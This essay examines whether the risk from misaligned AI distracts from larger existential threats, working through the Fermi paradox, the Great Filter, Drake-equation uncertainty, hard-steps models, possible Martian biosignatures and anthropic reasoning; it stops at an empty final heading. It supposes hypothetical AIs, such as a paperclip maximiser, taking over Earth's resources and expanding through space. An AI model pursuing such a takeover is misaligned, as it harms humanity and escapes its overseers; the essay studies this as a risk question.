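# Is the Risk from Unfriendly AI a Distraction from Larger Existential Threats?

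## The argument that AI risk is a distraction, and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster that permanently destroys humanity's potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be one example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts a worldwide totalitarian regime that new surveillance technology made impossible to overthrow, since people would survive but humanity would never regain its potential. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) lists such risks. Many people who study them put artificial intelligence at the top. They fear that someone will build a machine far more capable than humans, with goals that conflict with human survival.

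One objection to that ranking is based on the fact that nobody has seen any trace of another civilisation. Something must therefore stop nearly all planets from producing life that spreads through space. According to this objection, if hostile AIs were what usually stopped it, they would have spread through space themselves and we would see them. The main danger must therefore be something else, possibly something nobody has thought of yet, and worrying about AI draws attention away from it. "Distraction" here means distraction from other existential risks, which is a separate complaint from the one that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harms AI does today.

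### The argument in 2011

XiXiDu (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, made the argument in a few sentences near the end. Most of the long post argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, uses the better design to improve it again, and soon leaves humans far behind. XiXiDu suspected that each gain in intelligence would be harder to achieve than the last. The machine would also need chip factories and human labour before it could grow, and would have to persuade people to provide them before it was clever enough to do so easily. Some of this is out of date. XiXiDu asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter could reply that one had. The passage about space does not depend on any of these claims.

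That passage concerns unfriendly AI, an older term for what researchers now call misaligned AI, which is a highly capable system whose goals conflict with human survival or interests. Such a system need not be hostile to people. An AI whose only goal was to compute digits of pi would be unfriendly if it took over the world's farmland and power stations to run more computers. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a machine built to make paperclips that turns all the matter it can reach, including people and planets, into paperclips.

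XiXiDu reasoned that if life on Earth is nothing special, there should be other technological civilisations, and a single one in the observable universe might be enough to leave traces we could detect. We detect none, including any paperclip maximisers stripping the galaxies, so we might conclude that "unfriendly AI could not be the most dangerous existential risk". The argument appealed partly because it used data. XiXiDu thought that looking at the sky was the only way to test the fear empirically, short of building advanced AI and watching what it did.

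The claim is a modest one about how AI ranks among existential threats. One commenter pointed out that the argument seemed to dispute AI's rank rather than whether it is a risk at all, suggested a title to match, and later noted that the title had changed.

The passage on space is also in tension with an argument a few paragraphs earlier in the post. There, XiXiDu argued that most AIs would not try to take over the universe, since designers skilled enough to build such a machine would hardly forget to give it limits of time, space and energy. If most AIs stop early, we should expect to see no paperclip maximisers in the sky whether or not AIs are dangerous to the people living near them, so their absence is weak evidence about the risk. XiXiDu also assumed that the AIs that stop are harmless.

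### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The argument draws on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no other civilisations although the universe seems to offer ample room and time for them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised the question with colleagues in 1950. Bostrom gives the figures behind it. There are on the order of 100 billion stars in our galaxy and 100 billion galaxies in the observable universe, and many solar systems are much older than ours. Probes that could land, build copies of themselves from local material and send them onward could reach every planet in the galaxy in a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or in perhaps twenty million at a hundredth. Only one civilisation would need to launch them. If one anywhere in the Milky Way had done so when the dinosaurs died out, 66 million years ago, the probes would have had time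 to reach Earth three times over, even at the slower speed.

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) drew out what this means for our own prospects. He listed nine steps from dead matter to life that fills the universe: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and an explosion of colonisation. Since space looks dead, at least one of these steps must be much less likely than it seems. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes a given star system so unlikely to produce life that spreads visibly.

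Some arithmetic shows why the position of the filter matters. Let N be the number of star systems, p the chance that a given one produces a civilisation at our stage, and q the chance that such a civilisation goes on to spread visibly. The expected number of visible civilisations is

N × p × q.

We see none, so this product is probably not much larger than 1. With about 10²² stars in the observable universe, p × q is then at most about 10⁻²².

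If the filter is early, p is tiny. The usual example is the origin of life, which as far as we know may have happened only once on Earth, and which nobody had observed when Bostrom wrote. If the filter is late, q is tiny. An example would be a weapons technology that almost every advanced civilisation eventually discovers and that destroys those that do. If there is less filtering before our stage, there must be more after it. For example, if one star system in a million reached our stage, there would have been 10¹⁶ civilisations like ours, and each would have had at most about a one in 10¹⁶ chance of going on to spread.

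This is why Bostrom hopes that space probes find Mars lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets in the same solar system, it would have to start fairly easily. That would rule out one of the best candidates for an early filter and make a late filter more likely.

### The argument in 2026

Shmi (2026), in *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, also on LessWrong, admitted to having no good detailed model of AI and worked from two rules of thumb. One is Copernicanism, the assumption that humanity is not special among the stars, and the other is that straight lines on graphs tend to continue. Shmi accepted that an AI takeover of the Earth is a reasonable guess from present trends, but argued that anyone who extends the trends that far should extend them further, until the AI's growth is visible across space and an ordinary star suddenly brightens, dims or disappears. By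 Copernicanism, this should have happened in countless places, but astronomers have not seen it.

So either we are unique, or growth in energy use levels off before distant observers could notice it. By Shmi's rough estimate, humanity's energy use has grown by about 7 orders of magnitude so far, a factor of ten million, and would have to grow by another 3 to 13 to be noticeable. Unless we are unique, then, growth should reach some limit within the next 5 to 7 orders of magnitude. Shmi did not know what the limit was. Civilisations might well destroy themselves, though not by building an AI that consumes resources without limit, because distant observers would notice that. Shmi concluded that there was no good reason to worry about the usual AI catastrophe and many good reasons to worry about the Great Filter.

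XiXiDu's 2011 post only denied that AI was the top risk, whereas Shmi also ranked an unknown danger first. One reader asked whether Shmi was cherry-picking by treating the absence of visible alien civilisations as evidence against hostile AI but not against the assumption that civilisations are common. Shmi conceded that we might be the only recognisable technological civilisation, but thought we would then need to explain why we were so unusual.

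### The argument step by step

Neither post sets its reasoning out in order. With the gaps filled in, it comes to this:

1. Civilisations at our stage are not rare.
2. None of them has visibly spread through space.
3. So something ahead of our stage stops nearly all of them.
4. An unfriendly AI would itself spread visibly, so it is not the thing that stops them.
5. So a larger danger than AI lies ahead of us.
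6. So effort spent on AI risk is misdirected.

Step 1 amounts to the claim that p is not tiny, and the argument depends heavily on it. The claim is far from secure, since *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg's overview of work with two colleagues, reports a large probability that there is little or no alien life. In *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Gregory Lewis (2012) describes what the world might look like if the claim were false. Perhaps a given planet has one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, while intelligent life has one chance in ten of getting safely through an intelligence explosion. The sky would then be empty for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI would still pose a nine-in-ten danger to anyone who built it.

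Step 4 is older than either post's full argument. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, the researcher Katja Grace pointed out that if an AI took over the reachable universe, our star system would have passed the entire filter, even if no human lived to see it. Lewis took the same idea from a parenthetical remark of Hanson's and built a post around it. People still miss this point. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's reference article *Great Filter* credits Grace with the observation in 2010 and notes that even Bostrom had included AI among the candidates for the filter. Step 4 also requires that AIs that displace their makers nearly always go on to expand.

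If steps 1 to 4 hold, a higher probability for one of the two dangers means a lower probability for the other. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, calls them "anti-correlated". According to Lewis, the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should expect an expanding AI to be the main threat, and if you are confident that AI is the main threat, you should think that most of the filter lies behind us.

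Step 5 does not follow from the earlier steps, because a late filter need not be a danger. A commenter on Lewis's post speculated that the smallest self-sustaining industrial economy might be too big to fit in a starship. Civilisations would then expand only as far as they could deliver spare parts, and their expansion would end without a catastrophe. *Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior*, a later LessWrong post, starts from the same absence of galaxy-sized AIs and concludes that aggressive expansion must be a losing strategy, which would also leave the sky empty without a catastrophe.

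If the late filter does kill, though, "larger" is an understatement. With q at one in 10¹⁶, practically every civilisation at our stage would die of it, leaving very little probability for AI. Someone in the same comment thread concluded that a late filter which AI does not explain points to an unidentified risk much more likely than an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. The reply was that assuming a late filter is "both uncertain and decisive if made". That seems right, because the argument relies almost entirely on step 3, which is only as good as step 1.

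### Probability and priority

Steps 1 to 5 are about what is likely to happen, while step 6 is about where money and people should go. Step 6 therefore requires an extra premise about marginal value, the good that the next unit of money or work would do. Effort on AI is misdirected only if that next unit would do more good elsewhere. This doesn't follow from another hazard being the most probable, because spending more on that hazard might do little good.

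Suppose the first five steps are right and a late filter lies ahead of us. According to the EA Forum article, this could be a reason to work harder on existential risk, since the danger is greater than we thought, or to work less on it, since by assumption no civilisation so far has got past the filter. If nobody has identified the hazard, it is also hard to know how to work on it. Work on AI could still be valuable in the meantime. One commenter on Shmi's post would rather humans reach the filter safe and in control, even if it limits their future, than have an AI convert the Earth to paperclips before they get there.

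After Grace convinced Hanson that the filter probably lies ahead, he drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and, as he wrote in *Beware Future Filters* (2010), became far more eager to improve humanity's refuges, places where some people might survive a catastrophe. People can build a refuge without knowing exactly which catastrophe is coming. This is a reason to fund refuges, but it would take a further comparison to show that the money should come out of work on AI.

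One can equally accept step 6 and reject the steps before it. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) argues for giving AI a low priority, starting from the premise that a superintelligence with no connection to the outside world is harmless. Most of XiXiDu's post takes the same approach. If machines cannot improve themselves quickly, and people can learn from small mistakes, there may be better uses for the money even if Earth is the only inhabited planet in the universe.

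## What the empty sky says about dangers ahead

Eight of Hanson's nine steps are behind us, if we count our present stage as the eighth. Here p is the chance that a star system completes those eight steps and produces a civilisation like ours, and q is the chance that such a civilisation completes the ninth, a visible explosion of colonisation. An empty sky limits only the product p × q, so on its own it can't show whether the danger is ahead of us.

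You therefore need a belief about p to find the silence ominous. Hanson observed that biologists had a plausible account of nearly every step from dead matter to big brains, and that technological optimists had a plausible account of how our descendants would settle the galaxy. If both accounts were right, the universe would be crowded, so at least one is wrong. If the early steps are easy, the optimists vastly overestimate our chances of settling the galaxy. In *Re: The Great Filter*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1996) put our chance of ever starting a wave of colonisation at 1 in 10²⁰ if the filter lies ahead.

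A late filter would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom points out that a collapse that sets a civilisation back a thousand years would make no difference. On a planet billions of years older than Earth, a species could collapse this way a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves for good, that would account for only two of the roughly 22 factors of ten we need to explain.

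### Missing signals and missing colonists

Radio telescopes have picked up no messages, but this is weak evidence because we haven't been listening for long. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled planets that move at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life, and a "space age" in which a civilisation can send and receive interstellar signals. We could have heard from such a planet only if it was close enough (they considered hundreds of light years a generous limit) and its signals arrived during the roughly 65 years in which we could have noticed them. Across a wide range of model settings, the median chance that we would have heard something by now was below 42%, even with plenty of habitable planets. It was below 6% if other planets typically need about 4.5 billion years to reach a space age, as Earth did.

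The absence of colonists is much stronger evidence, since colonists have had billions of years to get here. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculated how rare they must be, allowing for the expansion of the universe. In this model, each galaxy has a small constant chance of producing something that spreads at a fixed speed and leaves no room for new civilisations. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, it would have filled half the universe by now had one galaxy in a million, or about one star in 10¹⁷, ever produced it. If one star in 10¹⁶ had, it would have filled more than 99.9%. At close to the speed of light, one star in 10²⁰ is enough to fill half.

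These limits are looser than the 10⁻²² figure for p × q, which assumes we would notice a single expansion anywhere in the observable universe. The difference matters little here, because sixteen orders of magnitude are also very hard to explain.

As Kipping discusses, if colonists leave no room for new civilisations, a civilisation like ours can arise only in a region they haven't filled. We would therefore find our own planet unoccupied even if almost everywhere else were full, so the evidence has to come from looking outwards. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight.

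Some astronomers object that there is no paradox to explain, since the search has barely begun. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) report this objection in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* and answer that a colonisation explosion would have been easy to detect. That seems right for colonists who rebuild whole galaxies, but it is less clear for quieter ones.

### Updating on an empty sky

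In a 2011 online discussion of whether AI could be the filter, Carl Shulman gave an example with four possibilities. Intelligence might be common and visible (20%), common but invisible (5%), common but self-destructive (5%), or rare (70%). It might be invisible because conservation-minded probes keep everyone's activities inconspicuous, or because interstellar gas and dust wreck even slow ships.

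We then look at the sky and rule out the first possibility. The other three add up to 80%, so we divide each by 0.8. The table shows the results beside the same calculation for an imaginary optimist who starts out almost sure that the universe is full of visible civilisations.

| Possibility | Shulman, before | Shulman, after | Optimist, before | Optimist, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common and visible | 20% | 0% | 85% | 0% |
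| Common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 5% | 33.3% |
| Common but self-destroying | 5% | 6.25% | 5% | 33.3% |
| Rare | 70% | 87.5% | 5% | 33.3% |

With Shulman's numbers, the silence raises the probability of near-universal self-destruction by only a quarter. Rare intelligence predicts exactly the same empty sky, and it was fourteen times as probable to begin with. The optimist has a much nastier surprise, going from 5% to a third. Shulman's point was that even if AI can't be the filter, this has little bearing on AI risk when the filter is probably early. (Giving extra weight to possible worlds with many observers would change the figures, but that needs a separate argument.)

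The 6.25% is the probability that nearly all civilisations at our stage destroy themselves, not the probability that humans go extinct. If intelligence is rare, our own risk could still be high or low.

### How wide the uncertainty about the past is

If p could plausibly be extremely small, it could explain the empty sky with little need for a late filter. Suppose the steps we have already passed cut a star's chance of producing a civilization that spreads by a factor of 10ᵃ, and the steps ahead cut it by 10ᵇ. An empty sky requires a + b to be at least about 22. If we think every value of b between 0 and 4 is equally likely, our average guess is 2, which corresponds to a one in a hundred chance of spreading.

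If a could be anything from 0 to 100, most of its possible values explain the empty sky on their own, so learning that the sky is empty only moves our average guess for b from 2 to about 2.02. If we started with the same beliefs about b but were sure that a was at most 20, the steps ahead would have to account for the rest, and the average would rise to 3.33, or about one chance in 2,000.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, tries to measure the real uncertainty. It uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

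- the rate at which stars form
- the fraction of stars with planets
- the number of habitable planets around each of those stars
- the fraction of habitable planets that develop life
- the fraction of those that develop intelligence
- the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable
- the number of years for which they stay detectable

People usually put in one best guess for each factor, and the paper shows what goes wrong with a toy example that has nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If we set them all to the midpoint, 0.1, a star has a one in a billion chance of producing intelligence. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it is empty is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a few low draws can bring the number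 close to zero.

In the real equation, the term for the origin of life has by far the widest range of plausible values. Nobody knows how chemistry first produced something that could evolve. If it happened by random search among large molecules, the waiting time grows exponentially with the size of the molecule needed, so a modest change in the assumed size changes the estimated wait enormously. The three researchers centred their distribution on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, and gave it a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

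"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but a median of 0.32. Before accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilisations, it gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for it raises the chance to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The low figures come from finding nothing around a sample of nearby stars, and the high ones from the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

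They also checked which estimates the silence changed. The median estimate for the fraction of habitable planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the kind of silence. The median lifetime of a detectable civilisation started at a million years and never fell below 450,000 years. It hardly changed with the strongest evidence, the lack of settlement. So the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

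A range of 50 powers of ten is a judgement that readers may not share. In a more conservative version, the researchers drew each factor at random from other scientists' published guesses. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, again before taking the silence into account. According to the paper, the conclusion that the improbable step is probably in the past holds unless the uncertainty about past steps shrinks below about seven powers of ten, or the fraction of species that become detectable is radically uncertain too.

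Someone worried about an unknown late hazard should question the second exception. The paper lets that fraction vary only between 1 in 100 and 1, although it acknowledges that there are no clear arguments for any particular range. This comes close to assuming that there is no late filter. Anyone willing to believe that some technology destroys all but one in 10¹⁶ civilisations will want a much wider range, but they would need a reason for it, and it's hard to find one for a hazard that nobody has described. For the origin of life, the chemistry at least gives some reason to take very small numbers seriously.

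### Were the early steps hard?

Another argument aims to show that p is small, not just uncertain. The physicist Brandon Carter made it in 1983, and Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) describe it before disputing it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence, since evolution and the burning of stars seem unrelated. Carter preferred a third explanation, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so it appears on only a few lucky planets and tends to appear late on those.

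It implies that at least one step was hard, which Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as unlikely to happen in the time available. If n steps are hard, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as tⁿ. Planets that succeed therefore finish, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time, which is halfway for one hard step and five sixths of the way for five. Newer models suggest that life on Earth has another 1 to 1.9 billion years, which puts us 70 to 80% of the way through. That fits several hard steps better than the one or two that Carter first proposed.

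Hanson used an example with locks to show what such a history looks like from the inside. You have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, which would take you on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost certainly fail. In the rare cases where you succeed, the two easiest locks take about their usual time, but the other three take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, so the hundred-hour lock takes no longer than the ten-hour one.

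The time that a hard step took on Earth doesn't show how hard it was. This matters because life began quickly. Wilman and colleagues note that Earth has had oceans for over 4 billion years and life for over 3.8 billion, and think this could make the origin of life an unlikely filter. But the early start is only weak evidence that the step was easy, because if several more hard steps must follow before observers can evolve, life will have started early on nearly every planet that has them.

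Hanson estimated that there were about nine hard biological steps. There were also two all-or-nothing steps: getting the right star and planet at the start, and not destroying ourselves at the end. If each of the eleven steps cuts the odds by a factor of 100, the total is 10⁻²², low enough to leave the observable universe empty. A biological step that hard has an expected wait of about 30 billion years. In this example, ten of the eleven steps are behind us, but our chance of surviving the last one is still only 1%. The steps need not be equally hard, though, and Hanson thought at the time that most of the filter was biological.

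Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps at all. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. People think these improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. But a step could seem unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have made the same step and died out without a trace. The first lineage to succeed may have left no room for others, or changed the planet so that none could repeat the step. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

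One of their examples is an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*. Its ancestors captured a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants and algae had done the same. Biologists had widely treated that earlier capture as unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed.

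Mills and colleagues also have a different explanation for our late arrival. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen level, and Earth has reliably had that for only about the last 9% of its history. Geologists can suggest several reasons why evolution would have been delayed, though Carter couldn't think of one.

If Mills and colleagues are right and the sky is still empty, then more of the filter has to be ahead of us, or spreading through space is much harder than it looks. But they don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They also leave open how many planets start out with the right mass, composition and orbit, and whether oxygen would build up on most of them. Removing a reason to think that p is small doesn't show that it is large. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's argument needs only the possibility that p is tiny, and Mills and colleagues don't come close to narrowing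 p to a range of seven powers of ten. Telescopes might eventually help, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps.

By contrast, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language, neither of which appears explicitly in Hanson's list or among the five candidates. A code is useless without machinery to read it, but in a living cell the code contains the instructions for building that machinery, so the two have to develop together. Their game-theoretic analysis suggests that evolution can get through such a bottleneck only along a narrow path, and that small disturbances push it off that path. They present this as a conjecture. If it is correct, both obstacles are behind us, and language is recent enough that planets with animals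 could be common while civilisations are rare.

### Life on Mars

Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless, and he thinks that if life arose there independently, the news would be worse the more complex that life was. If only microbes were found, the evolution of complex cells, animals or intelligence could still be an early filter. A fossil of something like a vertebrate would rule out nearly all of these possibilities, and he thinks it would be by far the worst news ever to appear on a newspaper's front page.

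Shulman's numbers give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that half of the 70% for rare intelligence reflects the possibility that life rarely starts, and the other half reflects later steps. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently would remove the first half, raising the probability of near-universal self-destruction from 6.25% to about 11%. If a vertebrate fossil left only 2 of the original 70 percentage points, the probability would rise to about 42%.

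This has become less hypothetical. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover came across a rock with pale, dark-rimmed "leopard spots", which scientists named Cheyava Falls. On Earth, such spots come mainly from microbes or from chemical reactions that can feed them. *NASA: Perseverance found possible biosignatures in Martian rock* (Stahl, 2025) reports the rover team's announcement in September 2025 that they had looked for explanations that didn't involve life, such as heat or acid, and that none fitted the rock's history well. The team calls the spots a potential biosignature, meaning that life may have made them but nobody can yet tell.

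That was still the position in late 2026, after researchers took a closer look at the carbon in the rock. One of the study's leaders, quoted in Geo News' *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026), said that the results did not shift the evidence towards or away from life. Settling the matter would take laboratories on Earth, but the sample is still on Mars. Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026) reports that NASA's budget proposal for 2026 ended the programme to fetch it after cost estimates had reached 11 billion dollars. China plans to launch a mission in 2028 and bring back Martian rocks in 2031, but ekriti.gr's *Ανακάλυψη-μυστήριο στον Άρη* notes that these could be very different from the ones Perseverance collected.

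So the rock should barely change anyone's estimate of the filter for now. Even proof that microbes made the spots would not be enough for Bostrom's argument, which depends on life having started twice. Life might have begun on one planet and travelled to the other inside a meteorite, in which case, as Hanson says, we would have learned little.

### Can we assume that we are typical?

Step 1 of the distraction argument, that civilisations at our stage are not rare, is therefore still a guess. Shmi supported it with Copernicanism, the rule of thumb that our place in the universe is not special. That rule has a good record in astronomy, where the Earth turned out not to be at the centre of the universe and the Sun turned out to be a fairly ordinary star. It is much less useful for estimating how often intelligence evolves.

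The trouble is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Bostrom compares two hypotheses. On one, intelligent life evolves on a good fraction of suitable planets. On the other, it evolves on perhaps one in a million billion. Both predict that every observer will come from a planet where intelligent life evolved, so finding ourselves on such a planet does not favour either, provided the universe is big enough to have a few successes in any case. We can't treat the Earth as a random draw from all planets. At most it is a random draw from the planets that produced somebody to ask the question. (Some philosophers think that our existence does favour worlds with more observers, and this is probably the best hope for rescuing step 1.)

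That we are typical is also only a starting assumption. One commenter on *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* thought it fine to suppose that other stars are like ours until there is enough evidence against it, and counted an empty sky as such evidence. Shmi asked why we should be so unusual, but there needn't be a reason if the early steps are a matter of luck, just as there is usually nothing special about a lottery winner before the draw.

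How much of the argument remains depends on how likely you thought the early steps were before considering the empty sky. With Shulman's numbers, there is a 12.5% chance that intelligence is common but something stops it from spreading visibly, and half of that covers civilisations that are merely invisible. In the other 87.5%, the empty sky is no evidence about which dangers are ahead. Bostrom adds that being alone would not make us safe, since intelligence could be very unlikely to evolve and also very unlikely to survive.

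## Whether our own existence makes a future filter likely

We can't tell from the empty sky whether p is tiny, meaning that star systems rarely produce civilisations like ours, or q is tiny, meaning that such civilisations rarely spread. Some philosophers think we can tell from our own existence. Somebody like you could have turned up in far more places if civilisations like ours are common than if they are rare. On this view, finding that you exist is strong evidence that p is large, and if p is large and the sky is empty, q must be tiny. Step 1 of the distraction argument, that civilisations at our stage are not rare, would then have better support than Copernicanism provides.

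### Two rules and a coin toss

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, use a thought experiment to explain the two main rules for this kind of reasoning. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into the other rooms. You wake up in one of them, knowing all this, and have to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Then you learn that your room number is 10 or lower, and answer again.

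Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist in your reference class, the group you count yourself in, such as all humans. Before you learn your room number, you think heads and tails are equally likely, since everyone who exists wakes up in a room either way. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so you should now think heads is 100 times as likely as tails, which gives heads a probability of 100/101.

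Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a possible world's probability increases in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you. Tails puts 100 times as many people in your position as heads does, so when you wake up, tails is 100 times as likely. Once you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, only ten people could be you whichever way the coin landed, so the odds return to even.

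Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford philosophy thesis, gives both rules as formulas. Let P be the probability you would give a world on ordinary evidence, n the number of observers in it who have exactly your evidence, and r the number in your reference class. The weight of each world is then

SIA: P × n

SSA: P × n / r

and you scale the weights so that they add up to 1. SIA doesn't need a reference class, which is one of its attractions, since nobody has a convincing account of who belongs in it.

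If we treat the room numbers as human birth order, the SSA answer becomes the doomsday argument, according to which people who find themselves early in human history should expect that history to be short. SIA blocks this argument. In *Very Bad News* (2010), Hanson recalls that he rejected the doomsday argument in 1998 for this reason. He thought that your existence was strong evidence for worlds with many places for creatures like you.

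### Grace's three worlds

Katja Grace then showed that SIA has its own doomsday argument. *SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead* (2010) describes three equally likely hypothetical worlds, each with three planets. Life has three possible stages, and we are at the second. In every world, exactly one planet reaches the last stage. The other two planets stop before life begins in one world, before intelligence in another, and before space colonisation in the third.

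If each stage that a planet reaches counts as one observer, the three worlds contain 3, 5 and 7 observers, so under SIA their odds are 3:5:7. You also know that you are at the middle stage, which has one observer in the first world, one in the second and three in the third, so the odds become 1:1:3. The probability that the filter lies ahead rises from a third to three fifths. Grace adds that with a realistic number of planets, the 3 in the final odds would be enormous.

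SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday argument but not this one, a puzzle Grace discusses in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. A short human history and a long one each contain one person with your place in the order of births, so SIA does not change their relative odds. But worlds with early filters and worlds with late filters differ in how many planets reach our stage, and SIA weights each world by that number.

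In an honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) tested whether the result holds under other rules. Grace added a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, under which a world gains probability in proportion to the chance that anybody in it has exactly your experiences. That chance is usually greater when there are more civilisations at our stage, so this rule tends to agree with SIA. Grace found that both rules reliably raise the estimated risk of human extinction, while the effect of SSA depends on some of the parameters, including the choice of reference class.

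In the example of the three worlds, each world starts with a probability of 33%. The table gives their probabilities after applying SSA with four different reference classes, and after applying SIA.

| Rule | Filter before life | Filter before intelligence | Filter before space colonisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSA, only our stage | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, our stage and earlier | 40% | 20% | 40% |
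| SSA, our stage and later | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| SSA, all stages | 35% | 21% | 45% |
| SIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |

If you count yourself only among civilisations at our stage, the probability of a late filter doesn't change, because everyone in that class is in your position in every possible world. The wider classes all raise it. If the one successful planet went on to have vastly more observers than the others, as it would if its civilisation settled the galaxy, the two classes that include later stages would give almost the same answer as the self-indication assumption (SIA).

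Grace concluded that we must raise our estimate of extinction risk if we are confident that one of the three rules is correct. This is a little too strong for someone who is sure of SSA with the narrowest class. But none of the rows lowers the chance of a late filter, so anyone unsure which rule is right should raise their estimate of that chance at least somewhat.

Hanson had relied on SIA for twelve years, so the argument put him in an awkward position. He accepted it, but he didn't become certain of doom. Later that year he still thought almost all of the filter was most likely behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, but he wasn't willing to risk our future on that.

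### How far belief moves

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post by Xu based on interviews with Carl Shulman, gives a simple model of the effect's strength. Suppose we know p × q is 10⁻¹⁰. (This is a much weaker filter than the 10⁻²² discussed earlier, but the method is the same.) We have no idea how the difficulty divides between past and future, so we treat every order of magnitude for p from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 as equally likely. Since the product is fixed, choosing p also determines q.

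Under SIA, we then multiply the probability of each value of p by p, because a world where civilisations are ten times as common has ten times as many observers at our stage. After this, the probability that p is below some value x is almost exactly x.

| Chance of reaching our stage (p) | Chance of then spreading (q) | Before SIA | After SIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ | 10% | 90% |
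| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 9% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 0.9% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ to 1 | 70% | 0.1% |

On average, we first expected five of the ten factors of ten to be behind us and five ahead. We now expect about 0.4 behind us and 9.6 ahead. The probability that a civilisation like ours has a better than one in a thousand chance of spreading has fallen from 30% to about one in ten million.

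Xu notes that SIA raises p less than the model implies. If p were close to 1, there would be civilisations near enough for us to have noticed them, so SIA raises p only until a higher value would make an empty galaxy too surprising.

Under SIA, starting out sceptical of late filters does little to avoid the conclusion that a large one is likely. In a passage that Xu quotes, Grace imagines someone who thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that half of the filter is ahead, and is otherwise sure that at most one factor of ten is ahead. Suppose the whole filter is 22 factors of ten. Then 11 are behind us if half is ahead, and at least 21 are behind us if at most one is ahead. Civilisations at our stage are at least ten billion times rarer in the second case. SIA therefore turns odds of a billion to one against the large late filter into odds of at least ten to one in favour.

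This matters for the idea of an unidentified hazard, because under SIA even the little reason we have to believe in a danger that nobody can describe is enough. But the hazard doesn't have to be deadly. When Shulman applied SIA to his four possibilities from the previous section, leaving simulations aside, rare intelligence dropped out, leaving a 50% chance of universal self-destruction and a 50% chance of aliens we can't see.

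### Slow expansion and rare expansion

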